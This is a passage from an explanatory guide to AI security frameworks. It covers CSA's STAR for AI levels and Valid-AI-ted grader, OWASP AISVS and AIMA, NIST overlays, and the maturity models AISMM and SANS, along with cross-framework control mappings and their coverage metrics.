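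| Level 2 | An AI-CAIQ with a passing score, plus third-party assurance under ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, both, or SOC 2 | The automated grader and an outside auditor |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC 27001 is an older equivalent for information security. SOC 2 is a type of report in which an independent accounting firm examines a service company's controls. Many suppliers already have at least one of these, so the Alliance lets them add AI to an audit they would pay for anyway.

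Level 2 has changed a good deal since it opened on 20 November 2025, when an organisation needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed AI-CAIQ and a Valid-AI-ted score. For the certificate, an outside body had to examine the organisation's system for managing AI, but the Alliance did not list an outside audit of AICM's controls among the requirements. The organisation answered the questions about those controls itself, and the automated grader scored its answers. On the day Level 2 opened, Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced Microsoft and Zendesk as the first two companies to reach it. Zendesk's security chief described the result as "clear, independently validated assurance" of how the company manages AI. That description was fair for the certificate but would have been too strong for the answers on individual controls.

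In March 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance published *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026), under which the outside auditor also assesses the AICM controls as part of an ISO audit. This gives buyers considerably stronger evidence, but the designation is still called Level 2, so a buyer needs to know when and by which route a supplier earned it.

### Resubmitting to an automated grader

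In June 2025, the Alliance launched Valid-AI-ted, which uses a language model to score answers to its cloud questionnaire, and extended it to AI that November. SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance brings AI-assisted auditing to cloud computing* (2025) gives the terms for the cloud version. The submitter privately receives a score for each question and domain, with suggestions for improvement. Alliance members can submit for free as often as they like, while non-members pay $595 and can resubmit up to ten times. The Alliance's announcement of the AI version doesn't mention a different limit or give the passing score.

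With that many attempts, luck alone could get a weak questionnaire through. Suppose a set of answers has a 10% chance of passing each time, and that the grader's results vary independently from one attempt to the next. A non-member has eleven attempts in all, so the chance of at least one pass is

$$1 - 0.9^{11} \approx 0.69$$

For a member with unlimited attempts, it approaches certainty. This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because a language model will often give the same text a similar score the second time. If its scores hardly varied, a member would gain nothing by resubmitting unchanged answers.

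Resubmitting *changed* answers is the more serious problem. If the grader marks down the answer on model signing, the provider can improve its score by building a better signing system, which might take months, or by adding detail about key management and a reference to a policy document to its answer, which might take an afternoon. The grader would reward both because it scores the text. After a few rounds of feedback, a provider that only rewrote its answers could have an excellent score without having improved its security.

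The Alliance is fairly clear that the badge reflects the quality of the self-assessment. It certifies that the answers meet benchmarks for "completeness, clarity, and governance maturity". Reavis (2025), the Alliance's chief executive, calls the tool a "quality check" in *Valid-AI-ted*. If the aim is clear and complete answers, resubmission is useful because providers can use the feedback to improve their answers, and buyers get a better document. Providers also get their feedback in minutes instead of weeks.

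But Reavis also expects buyers to filter the registry by score, which he calls a "decision-ready metric". Buyers who do this start to treat a measure of how well a firm answered the questions as a measure of how secure the firm is. Suppliers already advertise their scores. TechIntelPro's *RegScale Achieves CSA STAR Valid-AI-ted Designation* reports that RegScale, which sells compliance software, scored 97.7% on the cloud questionnaire, but a buyer can't tell from that figure whether it came from the first attempt or the sixth.

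Publishing the number of attempts and the first score would only partly help. The Alliance gives the scoring rubric and the prompts to companies that license its cloud catalogue for use in their own products, so a supplier with access to such a product could practise on it before its first official attempt. A stronger remedy would be for the grader to examine evidence that is harder to rewrite, such as system configurations and audit logs. Reavis presents this as the long-term goal, with a registry that updates continuously from such sources.

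### Requirements written as tests

AISVS avoids some of these difficulties because a tester checks the product instead of reading about it. OWASP modelled it on the Application Security Verification Standard, its existing list of requirements for web applications. AISVS has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, starting with training data and ending with monitoring. One chapter covers agents and the software that coordinates them, and another covers the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools such as the retailer's order lookup.

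OWASP recommends the standard's three levels for different kinds of system.

| Level | What it adds | Where OWASP recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essential controls for every AI system | All AI applications, including internal tools and low-risk systems |
| 2 | Standard controls for sensitive data and consequential decisions | Production systems, customer-facing AI and systems that process personal data |
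| 3 | Defences against sophisticated attacks | Critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI, high-value targets and regulated industries |

A tool that summarises the retailer's own meeting notes might need only Level 1. Level 1 requirements apply to every AI system, so the retailer's assistant, which has a Level 2 target, must meet them too. A bank with a similar assistant would have reason to consider Level 3, because it works in a regulated industry. Different targets would be reasonable even if both assistants ran on the same model, because a successful attack on the bank's assistant would do more harm.

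AICM and AISVS both cover AI agents, but the two organisations behind them write differently, as the AISVS requirement on agents' keys and an AICM control show.

| | AICM, AIS-11 | AISVS, C9.4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Establish security boundaries for agents." | "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." |
| How to check it | At a model provider: find out whether the model can act as an agent, inspect its built-in safeguards and read its documented limits | Find the schedule, then compare it with the dates on which the keys changed |
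| What could still be wrong | The boundaries could be too loose | The schedule could be too slow, or the agent could have access to too much |

AIS-11 states an objective that covers nearly everything that could go wrong with an agent's access, but an assessor has to decide what counts as a boundary and whether the boundaries are tight enough. C9.4.3 states a test, so two testers with the same records should reach the same result.

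Suppose the retailer changes the assistant's keys every month but lets it read every customer's orders. The retailer would meet C9.4.3, but a good assessor would fail it on AIS-11. A careless assessor might pass it because the title of a policy document mentions boundaries. A firm would need many tests to cover what AIS-11 covers in five words, and it still couldn't be sure that the set was complete.

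C9.4.3 also sets no length for the schedule, so a firm that scheduled key changes every five years and kept to that schedule would technically pass. OWASP's research wiki helps with gaps like this. For each requirement, it describes the attacks the safeguard defends against, gives concrete steps for checking it, and notes where the available tools are still immature.

The two catalogues overlap more than this pair of entries suggests. AICM's MDS-08 requires organisations to compare checksums for their saved models at least once a year, and after any model changes hands. A tester could check that about as easily as anything in AISVS. Other AICM objectives are matters of judgement, so a "yes" to one of its questions can be based on anything from a dated record to someone's opinion.

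A buyer who puts an AISVS requirement in a contract should include the version number, as in "v1.0-C9.4.3". OWASP locks each version once it is published, so that reference will keep pointing to the same requirement. OWASP warns that identifiers may change between versions, and a reference without a version means the latest one, so "C9.4.3" alone could later point to a different requirement. OWASP was already working on version 1.01 when it published these instructions.

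### Public-sector equivalents

Governments and official standards bodies have been writing their own versions. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies use. In August 2025, NIST proposed a series of overlays for AI, each of which selects controls from that catalogue and adapts them to a particular use. The proposal covered generative AI assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. Overlays mainly help organisations that already follow SP 800-53, because their staff can adjust controls they know instead of adopting a second catalogue.

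NIST released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. The profile builds on NIST's more general Cybersecurity Framework, which describes outcomes that an organisation should achieve, and the profile explains what those outcomes involve when AI is present. It covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in cyber defence, and defence against attackers who use AI. AISVS covers only the first of these. A retailer with no AI products could still use the part about attackers, since criminals can send its staff phishing emails written by AI.

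ETSI, a European standards organisation, published a baseline security specification for AI in April 2025 and later turned it into a European Standard, EN 304 223. The specification is based on a voluntary code of practice from the UK government. It is much shorter than AICM and has 13 principles, which cover an AI system from its design to the end of its life. It separates what organisations "shall" do from what they "should" do, which gives buyers and regulators a minimum to refer to.

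## How are controls in one framework mapped to another, and what gets lost?

A firm that sells AI products usually has to deal with more than one framework. The retailer's model provider might hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, have duties under the EU's AI Act, fill in the AI-CAIQ, and have customers who ask about NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which is voluntary US guidance. All four involve assessing risks. A mapping is a table that shows which items in one framework correspond to which items in another. With a library of mappings, the provider can write one risk assessment and use it as evidence for all four, instead of writing four.

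Auditors can reuse documents too. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests that they examine any SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001 report a model provider already has when checking how it keeps up with changing laws. This saves time if the report covers the same product, but a SOC 2 report on the provider's billing system would be little help in assessing its models.

Mapping controls between frameworks depends on somebody's judgement that two items correspond. NIST's glossary entry *Relationship* reflects this by defining a relationship as the comparison that the mapping's developer "asserts".

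### One control in several frameworks

AICM's control A&A-01 covers policies and procedures for audit and assurance. For this control, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* advises providers to align those policies with standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 and to incorporate guidance from the AI RMF. This advice directs providers to the right documents but does not identify the relevant clauses.

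The Cloud Security Alliance maps its AI Controls Matrix (AICM) to other frameworks control by control. For its *AICM to EU AI Act Mapping* (2025), reviewers compare each AICM control with the Act's articles, recitals and annexes. They record full, partial or no coverage, justify the decision and describe any gap. Reavis (2025) reports in *Announcing the AI Controls Matrix and ISO/IEC 42001 Mapping* that the ISO/IEC 42001 mapping also points to ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 where their controls might close a partial gap.

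Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* links A&A-01 to three controls in NIST's SP 800-53: CA-01 (assessment policy), CA-02 (control assessments) and AU-01 (audit and accountability policy). The first two fit well, but the third is doubtful because "audit" in that part of SP 800-53 mostly means keeping system activity logs, while in A&A-01 it means examining whether an organisation's controls work. A provider with a logging policy but no plan for audits could offer that policy as evidence for A&A-01 and cite the mapping as support.

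Adrian Saxton's AI Adoption Controls Framework, an open framework by one person, shows a more successful case. In *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026) and *ISO/IEC 42001* (Saxton, 2026), the risk assessment control RSK-02 is a "direct" match for four items:

| Item | Saxton's description |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, 6.1.2 | Assess AI risks |
| ISO/IEC 42001, 6.1.3 | Treat AI risks and justify the controls chosen |
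| AI RMF, GOVERN 1.3 | Scale risk management effort to the organisation's risk tolerance |
| AI RMF, GOVERN 1.4 | Set up the risk management process through clear policies and procedures |

The retailer could use one well-kept set of records for all four. But the match with 6.1.3 applies only at Level 3 of RSK-02, where an organisation records its reasons for treating each risk as it does. If the retailer had a list of risks without reasons, it could honestly report that it carries out RSK-02 and still fail 6.1.3. A spreadsheet that listed the control numbers without the level would omit that condition.

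### Five ways for two controls to relate

Many mappings show only that two items are related. NIST IR 8477, *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), calls this a concept crosswalk. It sets out NIST's method for describing relationships more precisely, which includes five types from set theory. The table applies these types to MDS-09, AICM's control on signing models and verifying the signatures. The first three items compared with MDS-09 are invented, and the last two are AICM controls.

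| MDS-09 is... | Meaning | Example of the other item |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to | The content is the same, though the wording may differ | Sign every model, and check the signature at each transfer and each load |
| A subset of | The other item contains all of MDS-09 and more | Do the same for training datasets as well as models |
| A superset of | MDS-09 contains all of the other item and more | Sign every model |
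| Intersecting with | They overlap, but each has content the other lacks | MDS-08, on checksums for saved models |
| Unrelated to | They share nothing | LOG-13, on recording physical access |

MDS-08 and MDS-09 overlap because both require a check for alterations when a model changes hands. MDS-08 adds a yearly check, and MDS-09 adds proof of who signed the model.

The relationship between two items also depends on whether the mapper compares their wording (syntactic), their meaning (semantic) or the result of carrying them out (functional), so a label such as "equal" is incomplete without the basis for comparison. Scarfone and colleagues compare two NIST items on managing credentials that are nearly identical, except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The items intersect in wording, but they are equal in meaning if the two words mean the same thing in their respective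 documents.

The Secure Controls Framework, a large catalogue of security and compliance controls, uses these types to map the EU AI Act to its own controls. Each row in its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* (2026) has a label and a strength score, from 0 for no relationship to 10 for the closest matches. Most of the Act's opening articles aren't about security, but the published rows show how much judgement the labels involve.

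- **Equal (10):** Article 4, on staff's AI literacy, and a control on staff proficiency. The article, as the mapping quotes it, requires firms to take measures to ensure sufficient literacy. Under the control, they define, assess and document proficiency requirements. A firm that tested its staff, recorded that half had failed and did nothing more would arguably meet the control but not the article.
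- **Subset (10):** the opening words of Article 5.1, which introduce the Act's banned practices, and a control requiring AI to conform to applicable law. This is true, but a control that amounts to "obey the law" contains every article of every law.
- **Intersecting (8):** the ban on inferring emotions. The Act bans this in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons, whereas the control bans it everywhere. "Subset" looks like the better label.
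- **No relationship (0):** Article 5.1(h), on live biometric identification by police. This is also part of the law, so by the reasoning in the second row it should be a subset of the control on legal conformity.

Wrongly labelling two controls "equal" is the most harmful mapping error, because a firm may then not read the second document. If the controls only intersect, the firm will assume it has done work that it hasn't.

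NIST IR 8477 also has a "supports" relationship, for an item that helps achieve another. This often describes security measures better than set theory does. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists encrypting stored AI data among the mitigations for ISO/IEC 42001's item on development data. Encryption helps protect those data, but it can't establish that they are suitable for training a model. NIST IR 8477 lets mappers specify whether a supporting item is an example of how to achieve the other, an integral part of it, or a prerequisite. A buyer would want to know which, since a firm can do without an example but not an integral part.

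### Why mappings can't be chained

Mapping ten frameworks to each other takes 45 mappings, one for each pair. Using one of the ten as a hub reduces this to nine. The Secure Controls Framework is one such hub. The AI Act is mapped to its catalogue, and its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) ISO 42001:2024* (2026) maps ISO/IEC 42001 to the same catalogue. An item in the Act and an item in the ISO standard are not necessarily related just because both map to the same hub control.

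This fails even in a very small example. Let $a$ be filtering customers' messages, $b$ limiting what the order tool can return, $c$ logging every use of the tool, and $d$ rehearsing the response to a leak. Three frameworks cover two of these each:

$$A = \{a, b\}, \quad B = \{b, c\}, \quad C = \{c, d\}$$

$A$ overlaps $B$ because both include limits on the tool, and $B$ overlaps $C$ because both include logging. But $A$ and $C$ have nothing in common, so the retailer could meet all of $A$ without having done anything that $C$ requires.

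Saxton's two mappings contain a real case. GOV-01, the control on AI policy, is a partial match for the AI RMF's GOVERN 1.2, which is about building the characteristics of trustworthy AI into policies. The reason given is that the policy sets out permitted uses. GOV-01 is also a direct match for ISO/IEC 42001's 4.3, on defining the scope of AI governance, because at Level 3 the policy has to state what that governance covers. Chaining the two would link trustworthiness to scope, although all they have in common is that a firm might write about both in the same document. (Saxton doesn't make this link.)

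Some chains are safe:

| First link | Second link | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| A equals B | Any relationship between B and C | A has the same relationship to C |
| A is a subset of B | B is a subset of C | A is a subset of C |
| A is a superset of B | B intersects with C | A and C share something |
| A is a subset of B | B intersects with C | Nothing |
| A intersects with B | B intersects with C | Nothing |

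Even the safe chains require every mapping to use the same basis of comparison. If A and B have equal meanings, and B and C have equal wording, no particular relationship between A and C follows. Scarfone and colleagues similarly warn that the way A "supports" B may differ from the way B "supports" C, so users should check the purpose and assumptions behind each mapping. A plain crosswalk has no relationship types, so no chain through it is safe.

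### How much is covered?

Saxton's framework directly matches 47 of the 72 items in the AI RMF and partly matches the other 25. If $D$ is the number of direct matches, $P$ the number of partial ones, $N$ the total and $w$ the credit for a partial match, then

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{D + wP}{N}$$

Coverage is 47/72, or 65%, if partial matches count for nothing, 83% if they count as half, and 100% if they count in full. For ISO/IEC 42001, where 48 of 65 items match directly and 17 partly, coverage ranges from 74% to 100%. Saxton publishes the direct and partial counts separately, which is more informative than any of these percentages.

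GOVERN 1.5, which covers monitoring and reviewing the risk management process, has three partial matches in Saxton's framework. Saxton notes that even together they leave out planned monitoring between audits, so full credit for GOVERN 1.5 is hard to defend. Giving no credit would be too harsh, since a firm with all three controls has done much of the work.

Open Security Architecture rates how well SP 800-53 covers each AICM control as a percentage, and the average is 74.4%. Only 37 of the 243 controls in the AICM version it mapped (15%) have "full" coverage, which starts at 85%. Another 161 have "substantial" coverage, so 81% of the controls are rated substantial or better, and 99% are rated at least "partial". A vendor could accurately cite any of these figures in its marketing.

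Bregkou gives counts for AICM's mappings to five frameworks or groups of frameworks. "No gap" means the other framework fully covers an AICM control. The table shows these counts as percentages of AICM's 247 controls under three counting rules.

| Framework | Full matches only | Half credit for partial | Full credit for partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4, German criteria for AI cloud services | 85% | 92% | 99% |
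| ISO/IEC 42001 | 59% | 78% | 98% |
| AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents | 28% | 43% | 58% |
| EU AI Act | 20% | 43% | 66% |
| NIST AI RMF and its generative AI profile | 7% | 31% | 55% |

The rule for counting partial matches changes the frameworks' ranking as well as their percentages. AIUC-1 ranks above the AI Act when only full matches count, ties with it when partial matches get half credit, and ranks below it when they get full credit.

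These figures are percentages of AICM's controls, so they only indicate how much of AICM a firm might already have done if it meets another framework. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to AIUC-1 Mapping*, for instance, is meant to help organisations with an AIUC-1 certificate meet AICM. A firm that has every AICM control and wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead needs the percentage of ISO's requirements that AICM covers. The 59% doesn't measure this, because an ISO requirement with no counterpart in AICM would not lower it. AICM may well be useful to organisations seeking ISO certification, but the 59% that Bregkou cites when recommending it to them isn't evidence of that.

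Bregkou rates AIUC-1's alignment with AICM as "High", the same as ISO/IEC 42001's, despite its much lower percentage, because 97 of AIUC-1's 104 missing controls, such as those on physical security, are left to other standards by design. The other seven, which include AIS-15 on prompt injection, are gaps. Excluding the 97 raises full matches from 28% to 47%. This adjustment is fair for a firm that also meets the other standards, but for one that doesn't, the controls are still missing.

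### Studies of gaps in the standards

Two frameworks can match closely and share the same blind spots, so some researchers look for what the frameworks leave out. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) examined the AI RMF with its playbook, a risk toolkit from the ICO (the UK's data protection regulator), and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. Five researchers read the documents line by line and recorded a "security concern" wherever following the text as written could weaken security. Their agreement was high, at 0.84 to 0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four industry experts then reviewed a subset, and a finding needed support from three of them.

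The researchers identified 136 concerns: 78 in the NIST framework, 30 in the ICO's toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. They sorted these by root cause, such as an under-defined process or an ambiguous specification. They scored each concern for probability (1 to 5) and severity (1 to 4), and multiplied the two to get its risk. They then calculated several metrics from these scores, three of which have serious problems.

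| Metric | How the researchers interpret it | NIST | ICO | ALTAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Root Cause Vulnerability Score | How concentrated the vulnerabilities are | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Attack Vector Potential Index | Exposure to attack | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Compliance-Security Gap Percentage | High-risk concerns left unaddressed | 69.23% | 80.00% | 75.00% |

The root cause score is each cause's share of the total risk. The shares add up to 1, so their average is always 1 divided by the number of causes, whatever the vulnerabilities are. This is why the average is 0.25 for NIST and the ICO, which have four causes each, and 0.33 for ALTAI, which has three.

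The attack index multiplies each cause's share of the concerns by its share of the risk, then adds up the results. If concerns carry about the same risk whatever their cause, the two shares are equal, and the index needs only the number of concerns for each cause. For NIST, with 32, 20, 16 and 10 concerns, this gives

$$\frac{32^2 + 20^2 + 16^2 + 10^2}{78^2} \approx 0.29$$

The same calculation gives 0.30 for the ICO and 0.51 for ALTAI, matching the published figures. ALTAI scores highest because 19 of its 28 concerns have the same cause. The index measures how unevenly the concerns are spread over the causes, not how many there are or how serious they are. A framework with one trivial concern would therefore get the maximum score of 1, higher than the 0.25 for a framework with 400 serious concerns spread evenly over four causes.

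The paper's formula defines the gap percentage as the share of all concerns that are high-risk or extremely high-risk. The paper counts 49 such concerns out of 78 for NIST, 19 of 30 for the ICO and 17 of 28 for ALTAI. These counts give 63%, 63% and 61%, which differ from the published figures and are nearly the same for all three frameworks. The discussion section gives a third figure for NIST, 56.41%. It also gives ALTAI an attack index of 4.23, although the formula can't produce a number above 1. Madhavan and colleagues repeat the original headline figures in the abstract of their July 2025 revision.

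The list of concerns is more useful than the metrics. The ICO's toolkit suggests that organisations map data flows through their systems but doesn't require it, and the NIST material leaves "acceptable limits" undefined. Vague wording also makes controls harder to map, because two clauses that both specify "appropriate" measures look equivalent whatever firms do to meet them.

Some concerns may disappear in practice. Madhavan and colleagues first judged the ICO's advice to consult a data protection officer unenforceable, until the experts pointed out that a firm could document the consultation. They also acknowledge that the ICO's toolkit and ALTAI weren't written as strict security standards. They object to organisations using the two documents that way, a reasonable complaint that doesn't depend on the metrics.

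*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) is a vendor's broader comparison, which rates several frameworks "yes", "partial" or "no" on seven dimensions, such as supply chain and content safety. Cisco's own framework got seven "yes" ratings, and no other got more than one. One dimension, "unified integration", comes close to describing what Cisco set out to build. NIST's taxonomy of attacks got one "yes" and six "partial" ratings, so its coverage is 14% if only "yes" counts and 100% if "partial" counts too.

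### From controls to attacks

A gap matters when an attacker can use it, so some mappings link controls or weaknesses to attacks. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, standards need to specify which components to secure, what threats they face and what counts as adequate protection, and they need to be updated as the threats change. A mapping between two control catalogues doesn't directly address any of these needs.

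The usual reference for attacks is MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of numbered techniques for attacking AI systems. For example, *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025) links a weakness called "cognitive overflow" to ATLAS technique AML.T0029, "Denial of AI Service", and to "Unbounded Consumption" on OWASP's list of risks for language models. A security team that already defends against either can see which of its controls to extend. But the OWASP item is broader than the ATLAS technique. An attack that runs up the retailer's bill with the model provider without taking the assistant offline fits "Unbounded Consumption" better than denial of service.

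Mapping controls to attacks loses the most information when the attack categories are broad. OWASP's AI Exchange separates stealing a stored model from reconstructing one by using the system, because the two have similar impacts but need different controls. Limiting the number of queries makes reconstruction harder but does nothing to stop someone from copying the model file. If a table linked query limits to "model theft", readers couldn't tell which of the two attacks the limits address.

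HITRUST, which runs a security certification scheme, links one draft requirement to eight threats in a framework from the data company Snowflake, including prompt injection and poisoned training data. The link suggests that the requirement helps against each threat, but doesn't show how much. The categories are also unsettled. Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, argue that the field still needs clear standards for classifying weaknesses specific to AI. Chang and colleagues assign each of Cisco's 40 attack techniques to one objective, but note that many serve several.

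### Mapping with language models

Comparing AICM's 247 controls with the AI RMF's 72 items means considering 17,784 pairs, which helps explain why people use language models for the job. An AI system helped draft Saxton's two mappings on 9 November 2026, and Saxton reviewed them the next day. The mappings cover 137 items, of which Saxton marked 116 as high-confidence. These ratings are Saxton's own opinion, and Saxton gives no figure for how often the drafts were right.

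Such a figure could mislead, because nearly all pairs are unrelated. If each of the 72 items had three true counterparts in AICM, there would be 216 links among the 17,784 pairs. A program that labelled every pair "unrelated" would be 98.8% accurate but find none of the links. It would be more informative to report the share of true links that the model finds and the share of its proposed links that experts accept.

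Experts won't always agree on a mapping. Scarfone and colleagues hold that both mapping prose and using the mapping require human interpretation, and they recommend that other experts review a sample before the work continues. The same sample could also be used to test a language model. If two experts labelled it independently, their rate of agreement would be a realistic standard for the model to meet.

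The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Machine Readable Bundle (JSON/YAML/OSCAL)* (2026), released in August, lets compliance tools load AICM's mappings and look up a control's counterparts. A tool could also follow links from one framework to the next and fill in a third questionnaire without anyone reading the clauses. Such tools should therefore keep the relationship types and chain mappings only where those types support it.

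## How do the maturity models written for AI assign a level?

Mappings can mislead people about maturity levels as well as about controls. *SANS AI Security Maturity Model™ eBook* (Cochran, 2026) links each of the SANS model's five stages to AICM, and the Cloud Security Alliance lists related AICM controls beside the indicators in AISMM. The two models assign levels by different rules, so a compliance tool that followed these links from one to the other could wrongly report that a firm at SANS Stage 3 is also at AISMM Level 3. AIMA and a grid for AI agents that OWASP released in June 2026 each have their own rules too.

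### AIMA: completing the levels in order

AIMA keeps all five of SAMM's business functions as domains, along with most of their practices, such as Threat Assessment, Secure Build and Defect Management. It adds three domains: Responsible AI Principles (ethics, transparency and fairness), Data Management (the quality of data, who is responsible for it, and how the firm handles training data) and Privacy (collecting only the data the firm needs, using it only for its stated purpose, and giving people control over it).

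Data Management helps against poisoning, because a firm that knows where its training data came from is more likely to notice tampering. Fairness is separate from security, since an assistant could treat all customers alike and still give any of them a stranger's address. OWASP intends AIMA to cover trustworthiness and compliance as well as security, so a buyer who cares mainly about attacks should ask for the results by domain. This breadth also makes the assessment harder to carry out. Tripwire points out that no single team can own it, and that tools for testing bias or explaining a model's output are still limited.

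In SAMM, the two streams differ by practice, but AIMA uses "Create & Promote" and "Measure & Improve" for every practice. For incidents, writing a procedure and training staff to follow it would belong to the first stream, and checking how fast they respond would belong to the second.

According to SecurityCareers.help's *Building Trustworthy AI*, the assessor answers yes-or-no questions for each practice, and the firm reaches a level if every answer up to and including that level is "yes". A firm that also meets some of the next level's criteria gets a plus sign, as in "Level 1+". SecurityCareers.help calls this SAMM's scoring model, but it is closer to the rule OWASP dropped from SAMM in 2017 than to the current rule, which averages partial answers.

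The old rule gives each level a definite meaning, but it is harsh. Suppose the online retailer answers "yes" to every question about security testing except one at Level 1. It hasn't completed Level 1, so it stays at Level 0, which is supposed to indicate no appreciable activity. (A "0+" would be the obvious solution, though the examples that SecurityCareers.help gives start at "1+".)

AIMA's project lead, Meucci (2025), describes the answers differently in *AI Inside*, giving four possible scores: 0 for no maturity, 0.33 for initial, 0.66 for partial and 1 for full. This can change the result. Suppose the retailer's answers for one practice are 1 and 0.66 at Level 1, 0.66 and 0.33 at Level 2, and 0 at Level 3. SAMM's formula would give about 1.3. Under the yes-or-no rule, the retailer is at Level 1+ if 0.66 counts as a "yes", but hasn't completed Level 1 if only a full 1 does. A supplier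 that quotes an AIMA rating should therefore state how it scored the answers.

Like SAMM, AIMA has a lightweight and a detailed assessment. The lightweight one relies on worksheets, interviews and documents, with little checking. In the detailed one, assessors also look for evidence that the activities take place and are done well, for example by reading past risk assessments, and they collect data on "success metrics" for each practice. OWASP recommends SAMM's detailed assessment only to organisations that need absolute certainty about their scores.

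That is reasonable advice for a firm planning its own work, but a buyer would want to know which version a supplier used. Meucci's slides label one imaginary supplier "BAD" for offering its internal assessment report and another "GOOD" for offering a certificate from an AIMA assessment. But if the second supplier did the lightweight assessment itself, its certificate is also based on an internal assessment.

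### AISMM: inferring a level from a few signs

The Cloud Security Alliance modelled AISMM on its Cloud Security Maturity Model, which hundreds of organisations have used. AISMM has twelve categories in three domains.

| Domain | Categories |
|---|---|
| Foundational | Governance; organisation management; identity and access; security monitoring |
| Structural | Infrastructure; models; applications; data |
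| Procedural | Risk and provider assessment; AI-supported development and supply chain; privacy, compliance and audit; incident response |

Each category has one to three indicators at each level from 2 to 5, so the whole model has 48 to 144 indicators. AICM is much longer because it is meant to be comprehensive, whereas the indicators are only signs that a firm has reached a level. For each indicator, the Alliance explains in a sentence why a firm that meets it probably has the broader capabilities of that level.

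This saves a lot of work, and it is sound enough for a firm that met the indicators while building its programme as usual. If a firm reads the spreadsheet first and builds only what is on it, the indicators are no longer good evidence of the state of the rest of its programme. The Cloud Security Alliance also lets organisations replace an indicator with one of their own that represents the same level of maturity. A firm can then use indicators that suit how it works, but two firms at Level 3 may have measured themselves against different indicators.

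The Alliance tags each indicator with the kinds of deployment it applies to. In a "self-hosted" deployment, the firm runs a model on its own infrastructure. In a "PaaS" deployment, it reaches a model through a cloud company's managed service, and in an "API/SaaS" deployment, it uses a provider's model directly or through a finished product. The retailer's assistant is API/SaaS if the retailer deals directly with the model provider. If the retailer also runs its warehouse forecasting model on its own servers, it needs the self-hosted indicators for that model, although they do not apply to the assistant.

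To use AISMM, a firm first spends about half an hour comparing its programme with the general description of each level. It then sets a target for each category and checks the detailed indicators. The Alliance describes the levels as qualitative and expects different parts of a programme to be at different levels, so an assessment naturally produces twelve levels, one for each category.

The indicators were the least settled part of the model when it came out on 19 May 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (Mogull, 2026) reports that the public had made over 600 comments and suggestions on the categories, domains and level definitions, but had not yet reviewed the indicators. Mogull, the Alliance's chief analyst, expected feedback on which indicators were ambiguous, too aggressive or too lax, and explained that the Alliance didn't want to delay the model to wait for it.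 An imperfect indicator is probably better than none for a firm that only needs a plan. A firm that publishes its level should also give the model's version, because a revised indicator could change the level even if nothing at the firm has changed.

The Alliance discourages Level 5 as a general target because moving up from Level 4 is often a large and expensive step that may reduce risk only slightly. It suggests Level 3 or 4 across the foundational and structural categories for many enterprises, and higher targets where a firm's use of AI justifies them. Smaller firms, or those new to AI, might start with Level 2 or 3.

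### The SANS model: an average with caps

The SANS model has three pillars. Protect covers securing the AI systems a firm runs, Govern covers policy and oversight, and Utilize covers how well the security team uses AI to detect and respond to attacks. SANS Institute's *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026) has five questions on each pillar, with answers scored from 0 to 5. On testing, for example, a firm scores 2 if its ordinary penetration tests include AI systems but don't examine them deeply. It scores 3 if it simulates basic attacks on them and has matched its defences to techniques in MITRE ATLAS.

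If $P$, $U$ and $G$ are the mean answers for Protect, Utilize and Govern, the default weights give

$$\text{Raw score} = 0.35P + 0.30U + 0.35G$$

The weights depend on the industry. Govern counts for 40% in the government and defence profile and 45% in the education and research profile.

Two rules then cap the firm's overall stage. The Governance Floor Rule caps it at one above the firm's Govern stage, and the Minimum Pillar Rule caps it at one above the firm's lowest pillar score. Because Govern is one of the pillars, the Minimum Pillar Rule is always at least as strict, which makes the Governance Floor Rule redundant.

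The Minimum Pillar Rule can also assign a low stage to a firm that protects its AI products well. Suppose a firm scores a perfect 5 in Protect and Govern, but scores 1 in Utilize because its security team uses no AI. Its raw score is 3.8, but the rule lowers it to Stage 2, "Reactive/Policy-Emerging". SANS argues that a severe weakness in any pillar leaves a firm vulnerable however strong the others are. This argument has some force if attackers are using AI to work faster than human defenders can. Still, a customer who sees only "Stage 2" can't tell that the firm got the top score for protecting its own AI products.

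A third limit is the cap of 2 on any answer without evidence. A firm without any documents therefore can't get past Stage 2, but a firm that lacks them for only one answer scores almost the same. Cutting a single Protect answer from 4 to 2 lowers the raw score by 0.14. SANS Institute (2026) argues that a 30-person company with a documented Stage 2 is more secure than an enterprise that claims Stage 3 without documents. That may often be true, but we can't tell what the enterprise does from the fact that it lacks documents.

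Cochran requires a firm at Stage 3 or above to manage the identities of its AI agents and document a human owner for each agent, but the questionnaire's rules don't enforce this. A firm could score 1 on the question about it, do well on the other fourteen, and still be placed at Stage 3 or higher.

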